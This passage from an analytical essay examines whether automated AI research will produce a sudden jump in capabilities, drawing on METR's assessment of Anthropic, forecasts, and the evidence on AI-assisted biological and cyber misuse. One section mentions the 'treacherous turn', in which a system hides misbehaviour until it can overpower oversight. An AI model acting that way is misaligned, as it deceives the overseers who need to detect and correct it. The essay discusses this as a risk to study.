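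But AI models grew so much over the same years that an experiment close to the size of the latest model became more expensive even as each calculation got cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu counted these near-frontier experiments instead of raw computing power, their estimate of σ fell to −0.10. σ can't be negative in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments, and an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as software improves. That is implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI.

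Neither estimate is reliable. They rest on 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no data on how much computing power each company used for research over time, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate, that final training runs used only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and experiments used the rest. The wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but if it changed over time, the near-frontier estimate could be badly wrong.

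Ho and Whitfill consider the case in between, where σ is exactly 1. Automation then adds labour but not chips, so only labour's share of research spending counts towards the acceleration. They put that share at about a third, which means dividing r by three. The estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 become 0.4 to 0.6, and progress slows after full automation instead of exploding. The 17-month calculation leaves out this adjustment, which would reverse its result on its own.

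Even if chips limit the pace of software progress, that limit may be high. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson gives an example where σ is about 0.83. An unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then make software progress about 30 times as fast. This limit rules out a runaway explosion, but a speedup of that size would easily count as a jump.

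Software progress may also let a company run more and more experiments on the same chips. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, note that better algorithms have repeatedly cut the computing power that an experiment needs. But the same algorithms also let a company train a better model on all of its chips, so testing an idea near the scale of the best model takes up as large a share of the chips as before. The argument therefore depends on small experiments being informative. Chan and colleagues say that researchers can already extrapolate from very small experiments, but that nobody knows how well this will work as models grow.

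Past AI progress gives some reason to doubt that automating research would produce a jump. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a large part of the measured gains in efficiency may come from a handful of changes that help most at large scale. If software improved mainly because companies kept adding chips, it would improve more slowly with a fixed number of chips. Cunningham and colleagues suggest instead that researchers looked for methods that work at large scale because they expected to have more chips each year. With a fixed stock, they might look for and find different methods.

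### Data and uneven progress

Epoch AI also suggests that most software progress may be progress in data. Better algorithms would then be useless without better data to learn from. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to sustain even the current pace after 2028, and people may struggle to write useful examples for systems that already outperform them.

AI developers have found a way around this in mathematics and programming, where a model can make many attempts at a problem and learn from those that pass an automatic check. This method also suits much of AI research. An AI agent can change some training code, run it, and measure whether the new model learns faster. In biology, by contrast, checking an attempt may require slow and expensive laboratory work.

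A shortage of data might therefore limit what the feedback loop produces without stopping it. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. Narrow capabilities could accelerate while broad ones continued much as before. AI might then be superhuman at optimisation and mathematics but still mediocre at tasks where success is hard to check. AI research would have jumped without producing a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, at least until some discovery in the narrow field, such as a way to learn from far fewer examples, improved broad capabilities too.

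The loop could also produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt, in which progress speeds up and then slows again. If AI can reduce only half the cost of training a model, the gains run out once that half is nearly free. Other improvements have a natural limit, since code that uses a chip at 50 per cent of its capacity can at most double in speed. Six months of faster progress at a company could therefore be the start of an explosion or only a temporary spurt.

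### Training time

A new leading model takes about three months to train, sometimes longer. In the example from Chan and colleagues, each generation would need software about 100 times better than the previous generation's to keep up a tenfold pace.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows why such delays matter. Ord uses "generation time" to mean the time it takes to go once round the feedback loop. The standard equation leaves this out because it treats improvement as continuous. But if the generation time can't fall below some minimum, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. Progress can still be faster than exponential, but it can't become infinite at a particular date, whereas in the standard equation it does so whenever r is above 1.

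A toy model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff illustrates this. Suppose the first doubling of computing speed takes two years. The automated researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. At that pace, infinitely many doublings would take place within four years. But if no doubling can take less than three months, progress speeds up to eight times its initial rate and then stays at that rate.

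Ord considers it plausible that a real intelligence explosion would follow a similar path. AI would first improve at its normal human-driven rate, then faster and faster as automation shortened the generation time, then at a steady but much higher rate, and finally more slowly as it approached some limit. This is close to the slow-then-fast trajectory, except that the pace stops rising well before progress ends. Ord stresses that a steady tenfold pace would still be dangerous.

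Companies might shorten the generation time by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, or by making training more efficient. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either could go, and that there is no direct evidence on how much slow processes would hold back AI research.

Ord also warns that a measured r can't show whether growth would become infinite, because that depends on how returns behave all the way up, and any measurement covers only a limited range. An r above 1 today is some evidence that an acceleration would start, but much weaker evidence about how far it would go. Wiblin (2026), who interviewed Ord in July, reports that Ord thinks AI probably won't set off an intelligence explosion by improving itself, though Ord doesn't rule it out.

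### Slower loops through chips

The analysis so far assumes that the number and quality of chips stay fixed. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds two slower feedback loops. In the chip-technology loop, AI designs better chips, and in the chip-production loop, AI and robots build more of them. The table gives the paper's rough estimates, which don't account for regulation or conflict.

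| Loop | Main delay | Chance that the loop can drive acceleration by itself | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training new models (about three months) | 50% | A trillion-fold |
| Chip technology | Adapting factories and making the new chips (many months) | 65% | A million-fold |
| Chip production | Building factories (years) | 80% | A hundred-thousand-fold, using energy captured on Earth |

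The slower loops are more likely to sustain an acceleration. Each doubling of spending on hardware research has historically produced roughly five doublings in computing power per dollar, though that spending covers equipment as well as labour. Chip production faces even weaker diminishing returns, because twice as many robots can build roughly twice as many factories. But these loops depend on physical work that takes months or years, and AI will probably automate them later than software research.

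If the software loop were too weak to accelerate by itself, automating AI research would give a temporary boost, and most of the later acceleration would have to wait for chips. In what Forethought calls the gradual scenario, progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and speeds up over time, until AI eventually doubles in months or less. That would look more like smooth acceleration than a slow-then-fast trajectory.

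If the software loop were strong, the jump would come before the gains from chips. Forethought also describes a bumpy scenario in which software improves about a thousandfold in a rapid explosion, then stalls until the slower loops catch up. A thousandfold improvement is about three years' worth of progress at recent rates. The jump could be much bigger. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that software has room for 6 to 16 years' worth of progress after full automation.

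The loops also strengthen each other. More chips allow more experiments, which eases the bottleneck most likely to stall the software loop, and developers can spend the revenue from better AI on more chips. In a simulation by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, fully automating software research leads to runaway growth within six years if AI also does just 5 per cent of the research in other sectors. Six years is long enough for people to build factories, change laws and copy the leading systems. An acceleration that depended on new factories would also be much harder to hide than one inside a single company's data centres.

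## How close the jump looked in late 2026

The best evidence on how soon AI research might start to speed itself up came from inside Anthropic and OpenAI. It persuaded several forecasters that the jump could come in 2027, although much of it could have other explanations.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, headcount, training compute and AI use. The data included scores for unreleased models, but METR did not try those models itself.

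METR measured Anthropic's progress with the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The true uncertainty is wider than the interval. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval covers only errors in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The estimate also depends on an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, because that determines whether ten points near the top of the scale represent more progress than ten points lower down. Other reasonable assumptions give estimates from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9. METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

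When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores understated how good its models were, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR's overall judgement that the pace had doubled also rests on evidence it could not publish, and not everyone on the team agreed with that judgement.

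METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its guess that AI caused about 80 per cent of it is much less certain. METR thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

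In informal emoji polls, staff said on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, but it is compatible with a doubling of the overall pace. Ho and Whitfill assumed in one of their calculations that labour accounts for a third of research input and computing power for the rest. On that assumption, making labour 12 times as productive multiplies total input by the cube root of 12, or about 2.3. By the same calculation, making the overall pace 1.7 times as fast would require labour to become about five times as productive.

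Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could accelerate other developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That may be the assessment's most important finding for anyone trying to predict a jump, but readers have to take it on trust.

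METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. But researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions might come soon.

### What the companies reported

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their AI research is done by AI. By this measure, Anthropic's model Claude led about 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude leads a task when it can do most of the work from high-level instructions while a person supervises. It led or collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the measured work, but did none of it with full autonomy.

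A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic got these figures. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the most detailed level. Claude investigated how people did the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model graded the level of automation. If Claude tends to overrate its own contribution, both steps would inflate the result.

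The 26 per cent figure also looks low beside METR's estimate. In the feedback-loop model described earlier, with r (the returns to research effort) at 1.4, fully automating 26 per cent of research would eventually raise the pace by only about 16 per cent. A 1.7-fold pace would require AI to do about half of the research. AI's help with the other tasks might make up the difference, or METR may have overestimated how much of the acceleration AI caused.

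Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for progress that AI has dramatically accelerated. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold requires that Anthropic observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and that the automation of research be a plausible cause.

Anthropic's public August risk report described a significant speed-up from AI, but one of less than twofold. A private version put the central estimate just below two, according to Brinsa, and METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly already crossed the threshold, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

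In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and in an amended filing on 10 November it said it had done so. The company based this conclusion on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, had already concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had met the threshold.

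A doubling by METR's measure may not be a doubling by Anthropic's. METR compared the current pace with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been a slow period for Anthropic. Anthropic's policy instead uses the fastest sustained pace before AI helped much. If that pace were 1.3 times METR's average, METR's 1.9 would be about 1.5 under the policy.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

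OpenAI published more detailed results in November. Without human help, its agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). They did well at checking training runs but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). The two reports are consistent if human direction makes a big difference. OpenAI's researchers still choose what to work on and judge which results to pursue, and the company expects overall progress to rise more slowly than its counts of code and experiments.

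### The forecast of a jump in 2027

On 10 November the AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward sharply, mainly because of METR's assessment. Lifland and colleagues derive from that assessment a 1.7-fold speed-up in progress from AI alone. (If the causes of a doubling multiply together, a cause responsible for 80 per cent of it contributes 2 to the power 0.8, or about 1.7.) Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November.

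Daniel Kokotajlo made that forecast, and he had put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) before 2029 at 50 per cent. All the forecasters now think a SAR will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Their estimates of the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028 range from 35 to 65 per cent.

They used several methods:

| Method | What it assumes | Forecast for a SAR |
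|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's judgement about which research to pursue keeps improving at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | The speed-up that staff report keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's published shares of automated work keep rising on trend | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | Each further point on the capability index adds more to research productivity than the last | July or December 2027 |
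| Davidson's toy model | Better software alone can drive an intelligence explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered full model | Only simulated futures with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 count | February 2027 (median) |

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them use METR's estimate or Anthropic's own data, and an error in either would shift several forecasts together. Davidson's model also assumes the point in dispute.

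The February date deserves little weight, because the filtered model keeps only futures that had a very low probability in the original model. If that probability was low because the model's structure is wrong, the surviving futures may be a poor guide too. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the forecast moved later, because most of the futures that had passed the first filter sped up more abruptly than that.

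Extrapolating the automation levels is also fragile, because the result depends heavily on the assumed curve. The share of work that Claude led rose by about 25 percentage points in the six months from February to August. At that rate, it would reach 92 per cent near the end of 2027. But new technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, on which the ratio of automated to unautomated work grows by the same factor over equal periods. That ratio rose about 35-fold in those six months, and another 35-fold rise would bring the share to 92 per cent by February 2027. In both cases, people would still be giving the instructions and supervising.

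Other forecasters moved in the same direction, but not as far. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Christiano, who gave slow takeoff its usual definition, now predicts very rapid progress very soon.

Some of the change came from forecasters catching up with evidence that was already public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that six weeks before METR published, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year.

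### Forecasts of a longer wait

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting competitions) when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June, reports median answers of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters, assuming it happens this century. This is an easier milestone than TED-AI, yet the dates are two decades later than those of the AI Futures Project. The panel answered before METR's assessment and before either company published its research figures, so some members may have changed their minds since.

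Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, had seen METR's results and still expected a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November, Erdil gave 2040 as the median date for full automation, but also gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, little more than two years away.

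In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but they don't assume that this automation leads to superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. AI research includes both kinds. Changes to training code are quick to check, but it takes longer to tell whether a new line of research was worth starting.

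*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) offers some evidence of such a gap. It compares forecasts of the length of task that AI can complete, measured by how long a person would take, with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. An extrapolation from benchmark scores implies that the best models in September could complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80 per cent reliability. That is 133 times OpenAI's own central estimate of about 12 minutes, and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes. When Naam compares the same models on both measures, the gaps shrink to 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google.

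These times are short partly because they require 80 per cent reliability. OpenAI's agents finished nearly half of the tasks lasting two to four hours, so at 50 per cent reliability the time would be perhaps a couple of hours. Unreliable agents can also speed up research if people can quickly discard their failures. Naam also has little data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration. The comparison is therefore weak evidence against a doubled pace, but it is a good reason to doubt that a company will soon prefer AI researchers alone to the best human ones.

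### Whether the doubled pace will last or grow

A company's rate of progress can double without any feedback loop. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread by a pseudonymous writer on AI, suggests that this may have happened at Anthropic. The best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI also finds an acceleration at that time, but warns that progress may not have sped up on tasks that are harder to verify.

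When nostalgebraist separated the developers, only OpenAI's scores had started rising faster in 2024. Anthropic's rate of improvement doubled in a similar way in late 2025. Each company therefore seems to have doubled its pace once, whereas a second acceleration across the industry, caused by coding agents, might have left the leading scores rising four times as fast as before 2024. Anthropic may simply have adopted large-scale training of reasoning models later than OpenAI did.

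This could also help explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes all developers. If OpenAI had already accelerated by 2024, most of METR's baseline period would include OpenAI's faster pace, so the measured increase after October 2025 would be smaller.

Mowshowitz replies to a different objection, that Anthropic made a single leap with its model Mythos and then returned to its old pace. The public models' scores are consistent with that, but the unreleased models that METR included continue the faster trend. This is evidence against a single leap, though a lasting one-time increase in pace would produce the same scores.

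The table shows why a year of data can't settle the question. It gives the total rise in an invented index since the change began. Before the change, the index rose by 10 points a year.

| Months since the change | Single leap, then the old pace | Lasting doubled pace | Pace that keeps growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15 | 10 | 8 |
| 12 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 18 | 25 | 30 | 38 |
| 24 | 30 | 40 | 65 |

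After 12 months, all three have risen by 20 points, twice as much as before. Only the last column leads to a jump. The scores at six months differ slightly, but with few models and noisy benchmarks, it would be hard to tell 8 points from 10.

Evidence about what is causing the progress could give an earlier answer. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose metrics that a company could track to gather this evidence. They argue that benchmarks are not enough, because most test software engineering and few test whether AI can come up with research ideas or choose between them. They also stress that no single metric is reliable by itself.

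One proposal is to run randomised trials that compare people and AI on research tasks. If a company repeated the trials with each new model, it could see whether AI's contribution was still growing. A better training method unrelated to AI assistance might double the pace of progress, but it would not by itself make the company's researchers more productive.

Headcount and spending data would also help show whether AI is replacing research labour. If it is, a company should be able to keep accelerating without hiring more researchers, and a growing share of its research budget should go on computing power instead of salaries. That share also rises when a company buys more chips for training, so it is much more informative alongside a breakdown of how the chips are used.

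How researchers spend their time may be the best guide to bottlenecks. If AI takes over coding but people spend as long as ever choosing experiments and interpreting results, the acceleration will probably level off. If AI starts to take over those decisions too, a jump becomes much more likely. Chan and colleagues suggest tracking AI's use in high-stakes decisions as a separate metric.

The companies have begun to publish some of this. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) covers how its researchers spend their time and how its use of agents compares with its labour costs. Anthropic has published its automation levels and how it used its computing power during one week in July. But the estimates of algorithmic progress that METR saw at Anthropic are among the redactions, though they would be the most direct evidence of whether software was improving faster for a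 given amount of computing power.

Without that evidence, outsiders may have to wait for more benchmark scores. In the invented example, the difference between a pace that stays doubled and one that keeps growing becomes large 18 to 24 months after the change. For Anthropic, that is between April and October 2027, and several of the AI Futures Project's methods predict a SAR by then.

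## The case that misuse and structural risks dominate the gradual phase

If the earliest forecasts are right, the gradual phase has about a year left, and if the later ones are right, it has decades. In both cases, the argument that misuse and structural risk are the main dangers until the jump has four premises:

1. AI can help people do great harm before it can overpower institutions by itself.
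2. Diffusion puts that help in many hands.
3. Slow progress gives developers time to find and fix misaligned behaviour.
4. Structural harms need wide deployment and time, and the gradual phase supplies both.

The argument compares risks, so evidence of misuse alone is not enough to support it. Even a small risk of misuse could be the largest risk if misalignment were still very unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

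### Amodei's ordering of risks by date

Amodei (2023), the chief executive of Anthropic, put AI risks in a similar order for a US Senate subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*. Short-term risks, such as bias, loss of privacy and misinformation, already existed or soon would. Medium-term risks would arrive in two to three years, when AI might be good enough at science and engineering for people to misuse it for large-scale destruction, particularly in biology. Amodei thought the same progress could also change the balance of power between nations, which is a structural risk. Long-term risks, some of which might threaten humanity as a whole, would come from systems with much more autonomy.

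Amodei spent most of the testimony on medium-term risks. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023), he said they had the most "alarming combination of imminence and severity". He thought long-term risks were too abstract for policymakers to approach directly, and that work on nearer risks could serve as practice for dealing with the long-term ones.

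Amodei separated misuse from loss of control by how much AI could do unaided, so misuse could still come first under steady progress, even without a sudden jump. He also warned that people could misuse highly autonomous systems, so misuse would not end when the long-term risks began.

Amodei's forecast about biology was specific enough to check. Anthropic and a group of biosecurity experts had spent six months studying the steps in biological attacks that require specialist knowledge. The models of 2023 could fill in some of these steps, but incompletely and unreliably. Amodei saw a substantial risk that, without safeguards, AI would be able to fill in all of them within two to three years, that is, between July 2025 and July 2026.

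### Biological misuse

A randomised trial tested part of this forecast at the start of that period. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions from June to August 2025. About half could use the internet but not AI. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the target.

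The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). This difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.759).

This result offers limited reassurance, because so few people succeeded that the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. AI also seems to have helped with parts of the work. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, and 69 per cent of the AI group grew cells, against 55 per cent of the others. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 per cent range of 0.74 to 2.62.

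AI helps much more with biology tasks that people do on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to more than 17 per cent. Laboratory work also takes manual skill, and novices may not notice when AI gives them a wrong answer. In the trial, models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

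The trial is evidence that AI could not yet fill in all the missing steps for novices in mid-2025. It can't show whether Amodei's forecast had come true by mid-2026, because models improved a great deal in the following year. Hong and colleagues also warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, suggesting that people with some training get more out of AI because they can judge its answers. On the other hand, the trial was easier than a real attack, since participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into one project.

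The danger from AI assistance depends heavily on who benefits. Suppose that 10,000 people can build a dangerous pathogen, and that one in a million people with this ability would try in any given year. That would mean about one attempt a century. If AI made each attempt 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the risk would rise by 40%. But if AI gave the same ability to ten million people, there would be about ten attempts a year. A large increase in the risk of catastrophe therefore requires AI to turn many novices into capable attackers, and the trial found no clear sign that it does.

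### AI-assisted cyberattacks

The evidence that people are misusing AI is much stronger for cyberattacks. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers use software that directs AI agents to search a target for weaknesses and exploit them. Its developers originally intended it for security teams testing their own organisations.

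The NCSC's explanation supports the premise about diffusion. The agency attributes the attackers' greater speed and lower costs largely to the wide availability of this software, combined with cheap open models and illegally resold access to other models. Amodei had warned in 2023 that bad actors might steal models or repurpose open ones.

But the NCSC said that none of the weaknesses were new and that good security practice can prevent nearly everything it has seen. The attacks are also easy to detect, although later tools may be stealthier. In its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the agency expects AI to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors without fundamentally changing their goals.

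Martin's article gives no figure for the rise in Britain, but Japan's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, publishes figures for Japan in *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026). The table shows how many reports of data breaches through unauthorised access the commission received from companies, with the daily average added.

| Period in 2026 | Reports | Reports per day |
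|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 |

The daily rate in October was about five times September's. The total of 2,094 was far above the 1,256 reports for the whole previous financial year, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The article says many of the breaches "are thought to be" the work of attackers using AI, but the regulator's document doesn't mention AI.

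The number of separate attacks probably rose by less than the number of reports, because a company and the contractor that stores its data may both report the same breach. On 13 November an attack on one Japanese service provider, Plaid, caused breaches at about 2,200 companies, according to Jiji Press's *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). If each of those companies filed a report, that attack alone would produce more reports than the regulator received between April and mid-October.

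Attacks on shared suppliers could also turn frequent harm into severe harm, because one successful attack reaches many victims. These attacks are becoming more common. In a survey reported by Jiji Press, the MM Research Institute counted fewer than ten breaches a month at Japanese providers of cloud-based business services until the summer. In November it counted 52, out of 237 breaches of all kinds.

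### Frequent harm and catastrophe

Most of the Japanese breaches were small. Companies gave the number of people affected in 633 of the October reports, and in 588 of these it was 100,000 or fewer. The breaches since April affected about 260 million people in total, counting some people more than once. That is roughly a third of Grey and Segerie's threshold for a catastrophe, which is a tenth of the world's population. But having personal data leaked is far less serious than losing one's life or livelihood, so the number of people affected is a poor guide to severity here.

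The evidence from Britain and Japan therefore supports the claim that misuse does frequent harm during the gradual phase, but it is much weaker evidence that misuse will cause a catastrophe. The NCSC forecasts in *Cyber chief* (2026) that the UK will face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Such attacks could be far more serious than a data breach, but even a long power cut in one country would be much less severe than a global catastrophe.

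Defenders have AI too. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the head of the NCSC said in a speech on 3 November that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. But one of the agency's technology chiefs expects attackers to benefit more at first, because automated defences aren't yet reliable enough.

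If open-weight models are four to seven months behind the leading models at hacking, software developers with access to the leading models have that long to find and fix weaknesses before anyone can exploit them with an open model. But a fix protects only the organisations that install it, so a hospital that updates its systems once a year would still be exposed for months.

The absence of an AI-assisted catastrophe so far is weak evidence about the risk. If the chance of one were 2 per cent a year, there would be a 92 per cent chance of avoiding one for four years. At 10 per cent a year, that chance would still be 66 per cent. People who think that misuse is the likeliest cause of catastrophe before the jump are therefore relying mainly on forecasts of what future models will help people do. Their view also depends on misalignment being less dangerous than misuse during this phase.

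### Finding and fixing misaligned behaviour

AI models misbehaved in 2026. The argument allows for some misalignment in the gradual phase, but it requires developers to discover and correct dangerous behaviour while their systems are still too weak to cause a catastrophe. Google DeepMind's safety plan relies on the same idea.

How well this works depends on how quickly developers can fix a problem. Suppose a company produces a new generation of models every four months, and needs six weeks to find a typical flaw and another six to fix it. The fix would be ready about five weeks before the next generation. If the pace of progress then doubled, as METR estimates it did at Anthropic, the next generation would arrive after about two months, before the fix was ready. Faster safety research could let developers catch up. Without it, the premise that they can fix flaws in time would start to fail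 during the gradual phase, well before any jump.

Many small steps can be as dangerous as one large one. If a company releases 30 models, and each has a 0.5 per cent chance of a catastrophic flaw that nobody notices, the chance that at least one has such a flaw is about 14 per cent. Gradual progress reduces the danger only if developers use what they learn from each model to make the next one safer. Years without a disaster might also make them less careful.

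Some flaws may not appear in weaker models. Yudkowsky gives the example of a system that does nothing suspicious until it can hide everything, which is a case of what Grey and Segerie call a "treacherous turn". Testing weaker models would not reveal such a flaw if they had nothing to gain by misbehaving.

Slow progress is therefore a good reason to expect fewer catastrophes from flaws that show up early and often, but a much weaker reason to think that developers have solved the underlying problem. The first conclusion may still be enough for comparing risks before the jump, because a hidden flaw is less dangerous while the system can't yet overpower institutions.

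### How institutions could stop depending on people

Structural risk could become catastrophic even if every AI system did what its owner wanted. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments, markets and cultures serve human interests partly because they can't function without people. People have some explicit control through voting and consumer choice, and some less visible control because these institutions need their labour. AI could remove the less visible control by doing that work instead.

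States need citizens to pay taxes, staff the bureaucracy and serve in the police and army. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that no longer needs its citizens in these ways to "rentier states", which live off revenue such as oil income and can therefore be less attentive to their citizens.

If a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on people's work and spending, and the rest from company profits, a general strike would threaten most of its revenue. If AI then took over most work, total revenue might double while the share from people fell to 10%, so a general strike would threaten only that 10%. Citizens might even be richer, if the government shared out the proceeds, and they could still vote. But they would have lost one of their main ways of putting pressure on the government between elections.

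Soldiers and police officers can refuse orders, so a government that treats the population too badly risks losing the support of its own security forces. A government with an AI-run security force might not face that limit. Making the AI more obedient would worsen this problem, which is why Kulveit and colleagues say methods for aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions are not sufficient.

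AI could also weaken the link between what the economy produces and what people want. Consumer spending is about 70 per cent of output in the United States, and about 60 per cent of output goes to pay for labour. Companies make what people want because people have wages to spend. If AI did most of the work, people would earn a smaller share of total income, and a growing share of production might serve other ends. Culture has a similar safeguard, since an ideology that destroys its followers usually dies with them, but it might survive if AI systems could keep it going.

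Attempts to protect people in one area can leave them more vulnerable in another, which Kulveit and colleagues call "shifting the burden." For example, if a government replaces lost wages with a universal payment, people can still buy what they need, but they now rely on the government for income while it depends less on them.

Kulveit and colleagues also distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative kind, people may be better off than today but have a shrinking share of influence. In the absolute kind, they may be unable to meet even basic needs. Relative disempowerment would be hard to notice, because growth and living standards could be rising. They suggest tracking it directly, for instance by measuring the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

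### Accumulative and decisive catastrophe

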